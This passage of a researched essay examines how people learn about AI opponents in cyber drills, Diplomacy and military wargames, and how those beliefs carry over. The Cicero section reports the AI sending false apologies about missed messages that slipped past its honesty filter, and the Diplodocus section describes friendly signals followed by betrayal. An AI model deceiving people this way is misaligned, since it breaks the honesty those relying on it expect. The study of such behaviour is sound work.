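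News reports don't always make clear what AI does in an exercise. The Jerusalem Post's *In first, IDF and US military hold joint cyber defense drill* uses the phrase "integrating AI", which could mean that AI attacked the defenders, helped them, or wrote the scenario. What the more than 100 Israeli and American experts who took part could have learned about AI depends on which of these it did.

### Asking defenders what they expect

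Researchers can collect people's own accounts during realistic exercises. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments run between July 2024 and March 2025, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who worked for two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. The researchers collected self-reports and other data to study the attackers' biases. These attackers were human, but the same approach could be used with defenders who face an AI.

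Software attackers allow a better test of how well defenders predict an attacker's next move. Staff could pause an exercise, save the state of the range and the attacking agent, and ask each defender how likely the agent is to attack a particular server next. They could then restart the agent from the same point 20 times. If a defender says 80% and the agent attacks that server in eight of those runs, the forecast was about 40 percentage points too high. With a human attacker, staff would see only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell whether 80% was too high.

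Staff would have to collect the forecasts before showing anyone the reruns. *AEGIS* (2026) uses language models to generate attack paths for large cyber defence exercises and evaluates how effective the training is. Projects like it could easily add forecasts like these.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

Even an accurate belief about an AI attacker may soon be out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

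Suppose a defender had trained against the best AI attackers of early 2026, correctly judged their ability to exploit flaws, and projected the trend perfectly. They would have expected attackers to reach Mythos's level in about November, but it arrived in April. Most trainees would have been further off, because they remember how the attacker performed on the day they trained and don't project a trend. A team that trains once a year relies on experience that is six months old on average, and older if the training range used last year's model.

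The change went beyond one model. In July, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that AI had gone from helping hackers with certain tasks to being able to play a part throughout an attack. A defender who had learned in an earlier exercise which stages still needed a person would have had to relearn this.

Epoch AI's finding also shows why a single estimate of "how good AI is at hacking" is too coarse. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different abilities, and the evidence for a jump was much stronger for exploiting. Someone who raised their estimate of everything an AI attacker can do after hearing about Mythos might have been as badly calibrated as someone who ignored the news. In Lee and See's terms, such general alarm lacks specificity.

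As with chess programs, an explanation should stay true longer than a forecast. A forecast such as "The AI attacker usually fails against us" could become false with the next model release. The explanation "Whether we catch the attacker depends mostly on our monitoring" has some support from the experiments with AI attackers and defenders, and a stronger attacker would not necessarily make it false. But those experiments used the models of early 2026, so a team that relies on this explanation should retest it with each new generation by comparing how often the same attacker gets through under good and poor monitoring.

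## Diplomacy and staff wargames: reading the intentions of an AI player

In the board game Diplomacy, another player may be an ally this turn and an enemy the next, so people who play against an AI form beliefs about its intentions as well as its strength. Military staffs face a similar problem when a language model plays a foreign government in a wargame. By contrast, a defender in a cyber exercise knows what the attacker wants and only has to work out how it will try to get it.

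In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the period before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and anyone who takes 18 of them wins outright. Otherwise the players usually share the points according to how many centres they hold. All players reveal their orders at the same time. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. In the full game, players negotiate in private before giving orders, and their promises are not binding.

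Meta introduced two AI Diplomacy players in 2022. Diplodocus plays gunboat Diplomacy, a version without messages, while Cicero plays the full game and negotiates in written English.

### Signals from a player that cannot talk

Gunboat players show their intentions through moves. For example, a player may support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking, purely as a sign of friendship.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play alone is poor preparation for playing with people. An earlier program, DORA, had learned only from games against itself and developed habits that people didn't share. It averaged 13% of the points against human players, slightly less than the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would get. The paper's program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play,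 but with a penalty for straying too far from the way people play. On each turn it considers up to 30 likely actions for every player, looks one turn ahead, and uses a trained estimate of how good the resulting position would be.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and another program, in 200 games. Each game had one AI and six people, who knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the points, higher than any other player with more than two games.

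Three Diplomacy experts then judged the programs without knowing which was which. Each expert studied seven games by each program, and no two experts saw the same games. They agreed that DORA was weak, but the first expert described Diplodocus-Low's strength as "exceptional", the second as "very weak" and the third as "very strong". They also disagreed about how well Diplodocus-Low cooperated.

The scores suggest how easily this could happen. Over 50 games, the standard error of Diplodocus-Low's average was four percentage points. Over seven games it would be:

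4 × √(50/7) ≈ 10.7 points

An agent that averages 26% could therefore easily look ordinary over seven games. The experts judged the moves as well as the results, but their opinions still seem to have depended on which games they saw. A player who has faced an AI seven times is in no better position to judge it than those experts were.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives a first-hand account of both systems in the collection that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026. In one gunboat game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players often see as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this to mean "I want to work with you", so he began to cooperate and left himself a little open. Diplodocus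 immediately launched a crippling attack.

Diplodocus may not have planned the betrayal from the start, although that is the natural conclusion. It chooses its moves afresh every turn, so the friendly moves may have looked best at the time, and the attack may have looked best once Zijlstra had lowered his guard. One of the three experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn. Diplodocus's training could also have taught it that friendly signals tend to bring gains later, which would be closer to deception.

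These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Diplodocus attacks only when a neighbour leaves an opening, the neighbour can work with it safely by guarding the border. Researchers could test this by loading the position from just before the attack, restoring Austria's missing defence and checking whether Diplodocus still attacks.

Zijlstra changed his play after facing Diplodocus, as poker professionals did when they took up overbets. Under attack, Diplodocus often gave up its home centres and pushed into areas that were easier to defend. Zijlstra now heads for such "safe areas" more aggressively, particularly Scandinavia and Iberia. He says this has generally been effective.

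But Zijlstra declined to copy Diplodocus's full opening as Germany, which was to build mainly fleets. This left Germany's western border weak and depended on France not attacking. Most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat. Zijlstra suspects the opening would raise his average score, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in. He may have understood the strategy and still preferred steadier results, so a player's refusal to copy an AI is weak evidence that the player has misjudged it.

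### Cicero's silences

Cicero combines a planning program with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. The planner first predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then picks Cicero's moves and the moves Cicero will try to get the other player to make. The language model writes messages to fit those moves, and filters remove any that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

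*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league and averaged 25.8% of the points, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told these players that an AI was in their games until the research was over. No message during the games showed that anyone suspected it, though one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game.

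*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for not telling players about Cicero. The researchers wanted to see whether it could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier gunboat experiments, several players had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it, though often without success. The secrecy made the test of Cicero's play fairer, but the league games therefore can't show what people learn about an AI when they know they are facing one.

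Zijlstra describes one way in which Cicero benefited from passing as human. When it was about to do something that would annoy an ally, the filters rejected every honest message it could write because each would have hurt its position, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise, saying that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often excused this as an understandable mistake and kept working with it. Zijlstra adds that the excuse worked less well when Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

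The players' reaction was reasonable if they thought Cicero was a person, since people do miss messages when a turn lasts five minutes. Cicero presumably learned the apology from human players, who often say this after a silence. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", but this honesty concerned its planned moves. An excuse about last turn's messages doesn't contradict any planned move, so a filter that checks messages against the plan wouldn't stop it. Someone who had read that Cicero was honest could have trusted it too much.

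### What players noticed when they knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which the human players knew AI was taking part. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other places. The human players entered their planned moves before each negotiation. They marked every message they received as true or a lie, marked their own lies, and guessed which opponents were AI.

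Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it also filled 99 of the 168 player seats. If it had been only as good as the people, it would have won about 14 games, with about a 1 in 100 chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero was therefore very probably the stronger player, though it was less impressive as a negotiator.

| Messages that people received | From Cicero | From other people |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient thought it was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
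| Software detected a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 21.1% |

The first two rows seem to show that people wrongly thought Cicero was the bigger liar. However, only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. The software also compared only promised moves with actual moves, so it would have missed a false excuse or a broken alliance, and the players may have noticed some dishonesty that it couldn't detect.

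People were poor at spotting each other's lies. Of the 45 deliberate lies they sent each other, the recipients caught five. The recipients marked 162 messages from people as lies, so about 97% of these accusations were wrong. Marking the same share of messages at random would have caught about three lies.

Players also lied to Cicero more than to people, marking as lies about 5% of the messages they sent to it, against 2% of those they sent to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues think the players believed that Cicero did not hold grudges. That belief has some basis, because Cicero's planning accounted for how a conversation would affect the current turn but not the relationship over the whole game. Its predictions still used earlier messages and moves, though, so a lie could have affected later ones. People may also feel less guilty about lying to a program.

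The study measured how well players identified Cicero with an F-score, which combines the share of AI players they found with the share of their guesses that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and people who had played Cicero before did better than newcomers. The rise may not show that people learned to recognise Cicero, because about two thirds of each player's opponents were Cicero. If the score treats Cicero as the target, a player who called every opponent an AI would have scored about 0.8. The advantage of returning players is more informative, although they may also have learned that most opponents in these games were AI.

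The main threat Cicero posed to human players was how well it moved its units, though those who lost might have thought it had talked them into losing. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, being able to send messages gained a copy at most about 0.2 supply centres on average, while playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Messages probably matter more against people, since copies of Cicero rarely persuaded each other.

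Researchers can now put general-purpose language models into the full game, whereas Cicero's developers had to build a special system to play it. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 paper on a system for testing such models, describes two games involving the model Kimi-K2. As France, it gave an ultimatum to a weaker model playing Italy, then invaded even though Italy had done everything it agreed to. As Turkey, it gave way to similar demands from a stronger model, o3, which eventually eliminated it. Someone who watched only one of these games would probably have thought Kimi-K2 was a bully or a pushover, depending on which game they saw.

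### How a language model plays the enemy

In a staff wargame, officers or officials play one side of a crisis, and a "red team" usually plays the enemy. When a language model plays the red team, the designers first give it a role prompt that specifies whom it plays and what that person wants. They then describe the situation, including the red team's forces and what it knows. The model writes its move, and an umpire decides what happens. The designers add the result to a record, which the model receives in full before its next move.

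*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which people, AI or a mixture of the two can handle every stage of a text-based game, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. Other systems, such as GenWar from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, connect the text to a detailed combat simulation. NextGen Defense describes GenWar as a "translator" that turns plain instructions into inputs for the simulation.

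As with the AI attackers in cyber ranges, this record can make a model seem to learn. Suppose Blue promises to withdraw its ships on the first turn and doesn't. On the third turn, Red, played by the model, refuses a similar offer and mentions the broken promise. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, haven't changed, but the text it receives now includes the broken promise, so Red's suspicion will last only as long as staff keep the record.

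An umpire that accepts every confident-sounding plan can also mislead players into thinking that Red is good at strategy when its plans are only well written. Staff could check for this by having a second umpire judge the same Red moves.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The scenario was a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team advised the US president, whose priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to a group of warships and avoid escalation, in that order. On the first move, the team set rules for using a new AI weapon. Before the second move, the weapon accidentally killed Chinese militia members, and the team had to plan a response. There were 21 possible actions over the two moves.

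The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams playing the same game, in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 matched them on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models were not closer to the experts.

On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to tell forces to hold fire unless fired upon, and on the second they more often increased defence production. Other results depended on the set-up. The models chose more aggressive actions when the researchers first had them write out a discussion between the team members. When the researchers added the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions, it fired at Chinese vessels more often, although one priority was to avoid escalation.

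The simulated discussions had little real disagreement, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". The researchers described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. A wargame designer who told one of these models to play a cautious general, and then a reckless one, might have got much the same opponent both times. The result may not apply to a model that plays a single leader, because each model in this study simulated a whole team.

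The experts never played against these models, so the experiment shows how much the models' choices differed from people's, but not what people would have learned from playing against them. The models are also several generations old now.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first version, the players avoided war, apart from some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

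League and Dawson had expected escalation because Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which they say contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in the game may matter more. But they say they can't tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, while Payne's players chose from a menu. An officer who had played against Red only in the third version could easily have concluded that AI is eager to use nuclear weapons, even though a single line of instructions may have caused that behavior.

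### Do officers learn about AI, or about one opponent?

Military organisations are adopting AI opponents. Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reported that a GenWar laboratory would open in Maryland in 2026, with AI agents playing staff advisers and enemy leaders. Its exercises are for commanders and civilian leaders, according to ExecutiveGov. Johns Hopkins APL also plans to create "adversary personas" to explore future conflicts. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that an Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform military wargames.

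The US Marine Corps scheduled Mindgame, a tournament of people against AI, for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. According to an announcement quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026), the AI is "not a scripted computer opponent" and adjusts its strategy during the game. It uses game theory, as Libratus did, so experience against it may be a poor guide to opponents based on language models. The announcement doesn't specify whether the opponent will also change between games, which players would need to know to interpret their results over the four months. Players will be able to discuss their games with a language model afterwards, but it is meant to improve their decisions, not to explain how the opponent works.

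Supporters of these exercises can argue that officers will encounter AI in their work and should learn how it behaves before a crisis. League and Dawson expect AI to inform national security decisions at every level and want it in wargames for that reason. According to AFCEA, GenWar's staff also use their tools to teach defence officials what AI can do for planning and analysis. Someone who has seen a model produce a made-up fact and then confident arguments for it may be more careful with the next model.

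Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that AI-generated adversaries can give young officers more realistic practice and make them more confident, adaptable and creative. Those would be real benefits, but an officer can gain confidence without learning anything accurate about AI.

The opposing argument is that officers learn the habits of one model with one prompt, then mistake them for the habits of a foreign state or of AI in general. Confusing the model with a foreign state seems more likely when it plays its part convincingly. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame wouldn't capture "how weird people are". The problem predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Emery, who found that when the US military replaced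 human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" but included more use of nuclear weapons.

Generalising to all AI is risky too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that systems trained over millions of games can find strategies that people would never consider, and that a drone swarm's behaviour may be alien to human reasoning. Playing against a language model that writes like a diplomat would do little to prepare people for either.

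The same agent can look strong or weak depending on which side it plays. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested an agent based on a language model on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargame platform. Over 16 scenarios, the agent won an average of 63% of its games against the platform's blue demonstration program but only 19% against the red one. In one scenario, it won every game against blue and none against red. An officer who had seen it play only one side of that scenario would have misjudged how well it played the other.

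How much officers can learn about AI in general depends partly on how much its behaviour varies between models and prompts. Suppose that half of all games against AI opponents end in escalation, but that the rate varies between combinations of model and prompt, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An officer who plays *n* games, divided equally among *k* randomly chosen combinations, can estimate the overall rate with a standard error of:

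√(0.09/*k* + 0.16/*n*)

After 20 games against one combination, the standard error is about 31 percentage points, and another 80 games against it would reduce the error only to 30. Splitting the first 20 games among five combinations would reduce it to about 16. These results assume an invented figure of 30 points for how much behaviour varies between combinations, but if the real variation is anywhere near that, officers will learn more about AI in general by changing opponents than by playing the same one for longer. If most models share certain habits, as the three in Lamparth and colleagues' study did in holding fire, officers could learn those habits from a single opponent.

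None of these studies or announcements reports measuring what players came to believe about AI, so they can't settle the dispute. Garinet and Murphy call for continuing evaluation of AI-assisted training. Evaluators could ask officers after the game how Red would have acted with a different objective, then run the game with that objective to check their answers.

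## Do beliefs formed in play carry over to new situations?

None of the wargame studies asked players what an AI would do in a new situation. Other researchers have asked people to make such predictions, or have recorded how much people rely on an AI after watching it work. Most of these experiments used a chatbot, a teammate or an automated adviser, so applying their findings to people who have only played against an AI takes some inference.

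### More games or more wins

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) studies a word game called Passcode, in which a program, WordBot, gives one-word hints and its human partner has up to five guesses at the target word. Eighty-nine people recruited online played either five or ten rounds, then answered a survey about how WordBot worked. The researchers had already analysed WordBot's behaviour, so they could check whether the answers were correct.

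People who had played ten rounds did not answer significantly differently from those who had played five. Ten rounds is a short session, so this doesn't rule out learning over weeks. But when Gero and colleagues compared the more successful half of players with the less successful half, they found three significant differences (higher scores mean stronger agreement).

| Belief about WordBot | Winners | Losers | What WordBot did |
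|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |

Accurate beliefs may have helped people win. A player who thinks WordBot is reacting to the last guess will take the next hint as a correction, when it is just another clue to the same word. But losing may also have led to the false beliefs. People who keep failing look for an explanation, as Villareale and colleagues saw in the drawing game, and it is easy to suppose that the AI remembers and adjusts. The losers probably had more evidence of how WordBot behaves than the winners did, because players who guessed the word early saw fewer hints. To find out which came first, researchers could tell half the players at the start that WordBot ignores their guesses, and see whether that half wins more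 often.

The link between winning and understanding is probably weaker with an opponent than with a partner. WordBot's hints are meant to help, and a player can hardly win without some idea of what they mean. An opponent has no reason to make its intentions clear, and a player can beat it with one trick without knowing why the trick works. In the cyber-defence game, players could expect the same score against the minimax attacker whatever they knew about it.

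Knowing how a system was built may not help much either. WordBot's general-knowledge database included the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A trainee who hears that an opponent has data on every known tactic shouldn't assume that it will use those tactics.

Graham, Zheng and Gonzalez (2006), in *A Cognitive Approach to Game Usability and Design*, followed five students who had never played a real-time strategy game. After a day of training in *Command and Conquer Generals*, the students defended an airfield in 12-minute battles for two hours a day over four days. The computer always attacked in four waves, but varied their timing and direction.

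The researchers asked the students to say how different seven kinds of unit, such as a sniper, a tank and an attack helicopter, were from one another, rather than to predict the enemy's moves. They plotted the answers so that units a student considered similar lay close together. At first, all five students grouped the units by physical features, such as whether they walked, drove or flew. After the last day, one student grouped them by what they could do, such as fight tanks. Two still grouped them by physical features, and the expert who judged the plots could not classify the other two.

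This was a pilot study with one judge, and a student could have learned to anticipate the attacks without grouping the units differently. But it suggests that a beginner may still think mainly about what the units look like after eight hours against a computer opponent.

### Extending what people have seen

Nobody can test an AI on everything, so people have to generalise from the cases they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

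For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. They saw no connection between, say, a question about a television comedy and an arithmetic problem. Beliefs from an exercise may therefore fail to carry over because people don't think the new situation is related. The researchers then favoured pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. The model predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

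When people did generalise, they were sometimes badly wrong. In one example, the model Llama-2 correctly worked out where one of three football teammates ended up after they swapped positions several times. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong. In another example, the model correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic.

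Vafa and colleagues also tested how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. If *b* is a person's estimate that the model will be right, their measure gives these credits:

model right: *b*

model wrong: *α*(1 − *b*)

The number *α* sets how much a wrong answer matters. It is 1 for someone who would use a model whenever they were at least 50% sure of it, and 99 for someone who needed to be 99% sure. When *α* is 99, nearly all the credit comes from doubting the answers that turned out wrong. The researchers scaled the results so that a perfect score is 1.

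At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). At 99% it scored lowest (0.379), while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest (0.392). The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence. But the gap at 99% is very small, and they calculated it from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using predicted beliefs rather than people's own estimates. A safer conclusion is that the better models were no easier to judge when mistakes had serious consequences.

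Vafa and colleagues explain how a better model can produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The user then sees the second model solve advanced calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. It gets 200 out of 300 right. The second model can do everything the first can, but it answers a smaller share of questions correctly because the user overestimated it.

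### Treating an AI's difficulties as human ones

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people make this kind of mistake because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

Teachers make similar assumptions about their pupils, usually with good reason. Suppose a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 20%. The strong pupil is three times as likely to solve a hard problem but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one, so solving a hard problem is much better evidence of ability. The weak pupil is four times as likely to fail an easy problem but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability.

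This reasoning fails if the problems that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, and did about as well on problems that most people failed as on those that nearly everyone solved. When 911 people predicted its performance, their average forecast fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

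People also read too much into single results. They raised their forecast of ChatGPT's success on another problem more after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies a difference of about 13 percentage points between the hardest and easiest sets. After seeing it fail, they lowered their forecast about five points more if the problem was easy.

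More experience didn't fully correct this. In a second experiment, people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. For one group, the researchers called the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo and showed its sample answers appearing as if someone were typing them. In the end, 34% of that group chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best plan. For the other group, the researchers called the same AI a "black box" and removed every human reference. In that group, 15% chose the AI for everything and 73% chose the best plan.

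Some of these mistakes may have been bad luck. Even someone who gave the AI all 30 easy problems would have had trouble telling its 66% from a human's 78%, because chance often produces a gap that large. Using the AI for everything also lowered scores only slightly, to about 13 correct answers in 20 on average, against 14 with the best plan. But both groups faced the same difficulty, so it can't explain why the presentation made a difference. An earlier and larger round of the experiment also found that fewer people used the black box for everything, but it did not find that more people chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux, who labelled the problems more clearly in the later round, think participants in the earlier one misjudged which problems were hard for people.

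A similar pattern appeared outside mathematics with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw some of its real mistakes, which were all equally useless as answers, though some were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is a more human mistake than an answer about baby food. Among people who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. The stranger mistakes therefore put people off a chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful.

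Other experiments support parts of this account. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices on someone's behalf, rather than whether it would get answers right. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared easy and difficult versions of everyday tasks and found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on the easy ones. That fits Dreyfuss and Raux's result for easy problems, although it concerns time saved rather than accuracy.

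The models in the 2024 experiments are now very old, and a current model would get nearly all of the school problems right, so the specific errors people made are out of date. But people may still assume that AI struggles where humans do, which would now mostly lead them to underestimate it on the hard problems.

These experiments did not test whether people judge opponents in the same way. If they do, they will expect too much of an opponent after a brilliant move and too little after a silly one. Kasparov saw Deep Blue find a very difficult bishop move, then assumed it would not have missed a draw. Someone who saw KataGo lose a ring of stones that a beginner could have saved might decide it was bad at Go, and would then lose every ordinary game against it. A trainee's opinion of an opponent may therefore depend heavily on which of its moves happened to surprise them.

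### Why some weaknesses are easier to learn

To predict where an AI will fail, a person has to learn its error boundary, which separates the situations it handles well from those it handles badly. Villareale and Zhu describe research by Bansal and colleagues on how different kinds of AI error affect people's mental models. A boundary should be easier to learn if it is simple and stays the same.

Suppose a simulated aircraft fails whenever the fight is below a certain height. A pilot has only two kinds of situation to compare, and might see each about 15 times in 30 fights. If the failure depends on a combination of five such conditions (height, speed, range and so on), there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of situation, and in 30 fights the pilot would see each less than once on average.

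A pattern of failures is also hard to learn when it is inconsistent. Suppose the aircraft fails in 60% of low fights and 20% of high ones. After five fights of each kind, about one pilot in seven would not have seen more failures in the low fights, and so would have no reason to suspect a weakness there. If the aircraft always failed in low fights and never in high ones, one fight of each kind would be enough to suggest the right rule.

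This suggests that people who know an AI only as an opponent can learn about a fixed one much more easily than an adaptive one. The claim is deduced from what makes boundaries learnable, not from an experiment on opponents. Libratus changed its responses to the bets the professionals were using, so the weaknesses they were studying were the ones most likely to disappear. Even a simple, stable boundary doesn't help players who never reach it. KataGo's trouble with rings was fairly simple to describe and lasted for years, but ordinary players hardly ever created a ring.

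Bansal and colleagues used people's performance to judge how accurate their mental models were. That can be reasonable when people do better because they understand the AI, but it is a poor measure when they can beat an opponent without understanding it.

### From opponent to adviser

People who practise against an AI may later get advice from one. They may rely on that advice too much (automation bias) or reject it when they have good reason to follow it (algorithm aversion).

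Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

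People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so something else about these groups could explain the difference. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the AI knowledge questions correctly, so the study also included very few experts.

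*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. On the easier images, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates, estimated with a statistical model, were 8.3% and 18.2%.

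The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response is what good calibration should look like, provided the description is true.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets. But the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for people's background in AI, and that background did not significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice. The cadets may have benefited from military training more generally, or they may have taken the task more seriously. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

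The study reports that the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44% and 45% of trials. But these figures seem to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change. With five easier images each and AI advice on four-ninths of them, the 236 cadets would have had about 524 trials with advice, and the study counted 516, nearly all of them. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often people distrusted good advice.

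None of this research measured experience as an AI's opponent. The background score covered experience such as using AI applications, writing code and hearing about AI in the news. A pilot who had only fought simulated aircraft might resemble the people with a little background and trust an AI adviser too much. It is just as plausible that winning or losing matters more, and that people who lost to an AI trust the next one too much while people who won trust it too little.

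People also get different evidence from an AI opponent than from an AI adviser. Players look for an opponent's mistakes because they are rewarded for finding them, while an adviser's mistakes may go unnoticed unless someone checks its answers. Practice against an AI opponent could therefore make people better at spotting errors, or it could leave them unprepared for errors that don't affect a score. The trust measurements in the air-combat programme don't settle this, because they concerned systems that were helping the pilots.

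Researchers could test whether beliefs formed in play carry over by randomly assigning trainees to practise against a strong AI, a weak AI or a person. All of them would then do the aircraft task with the same AI adviser, whose advice would be correct in a known share of cases. If the groups followed its wrong advice at different rates, the practice would have changed how much they relied on an AI they had not used before.

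### Correcting beliefs after play

The simplest correction is to tell people how the system works. Kulesza and colleagues studied this with a music recommender and, according to Villareale and Zhu, looked at how accurate mental models affected usability and satisfaction. Those outcomes matter for a music service, but a trainee could be very satisfied with an opponent and still be unable to predict it.

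Kulesza and colleagues also distinguish between an explanation's soundness, meaning that everything in it is true, and its completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. "The network does not learn while you play" would be a sound explanation of the drawing game but an incomplete one, because it doesn't mention that the game strikes out wrong guesses. A player who then saw the network's guesses get closer to the answer might stop believing the explanation. A complete description of every connection in the network would not be useful, though.

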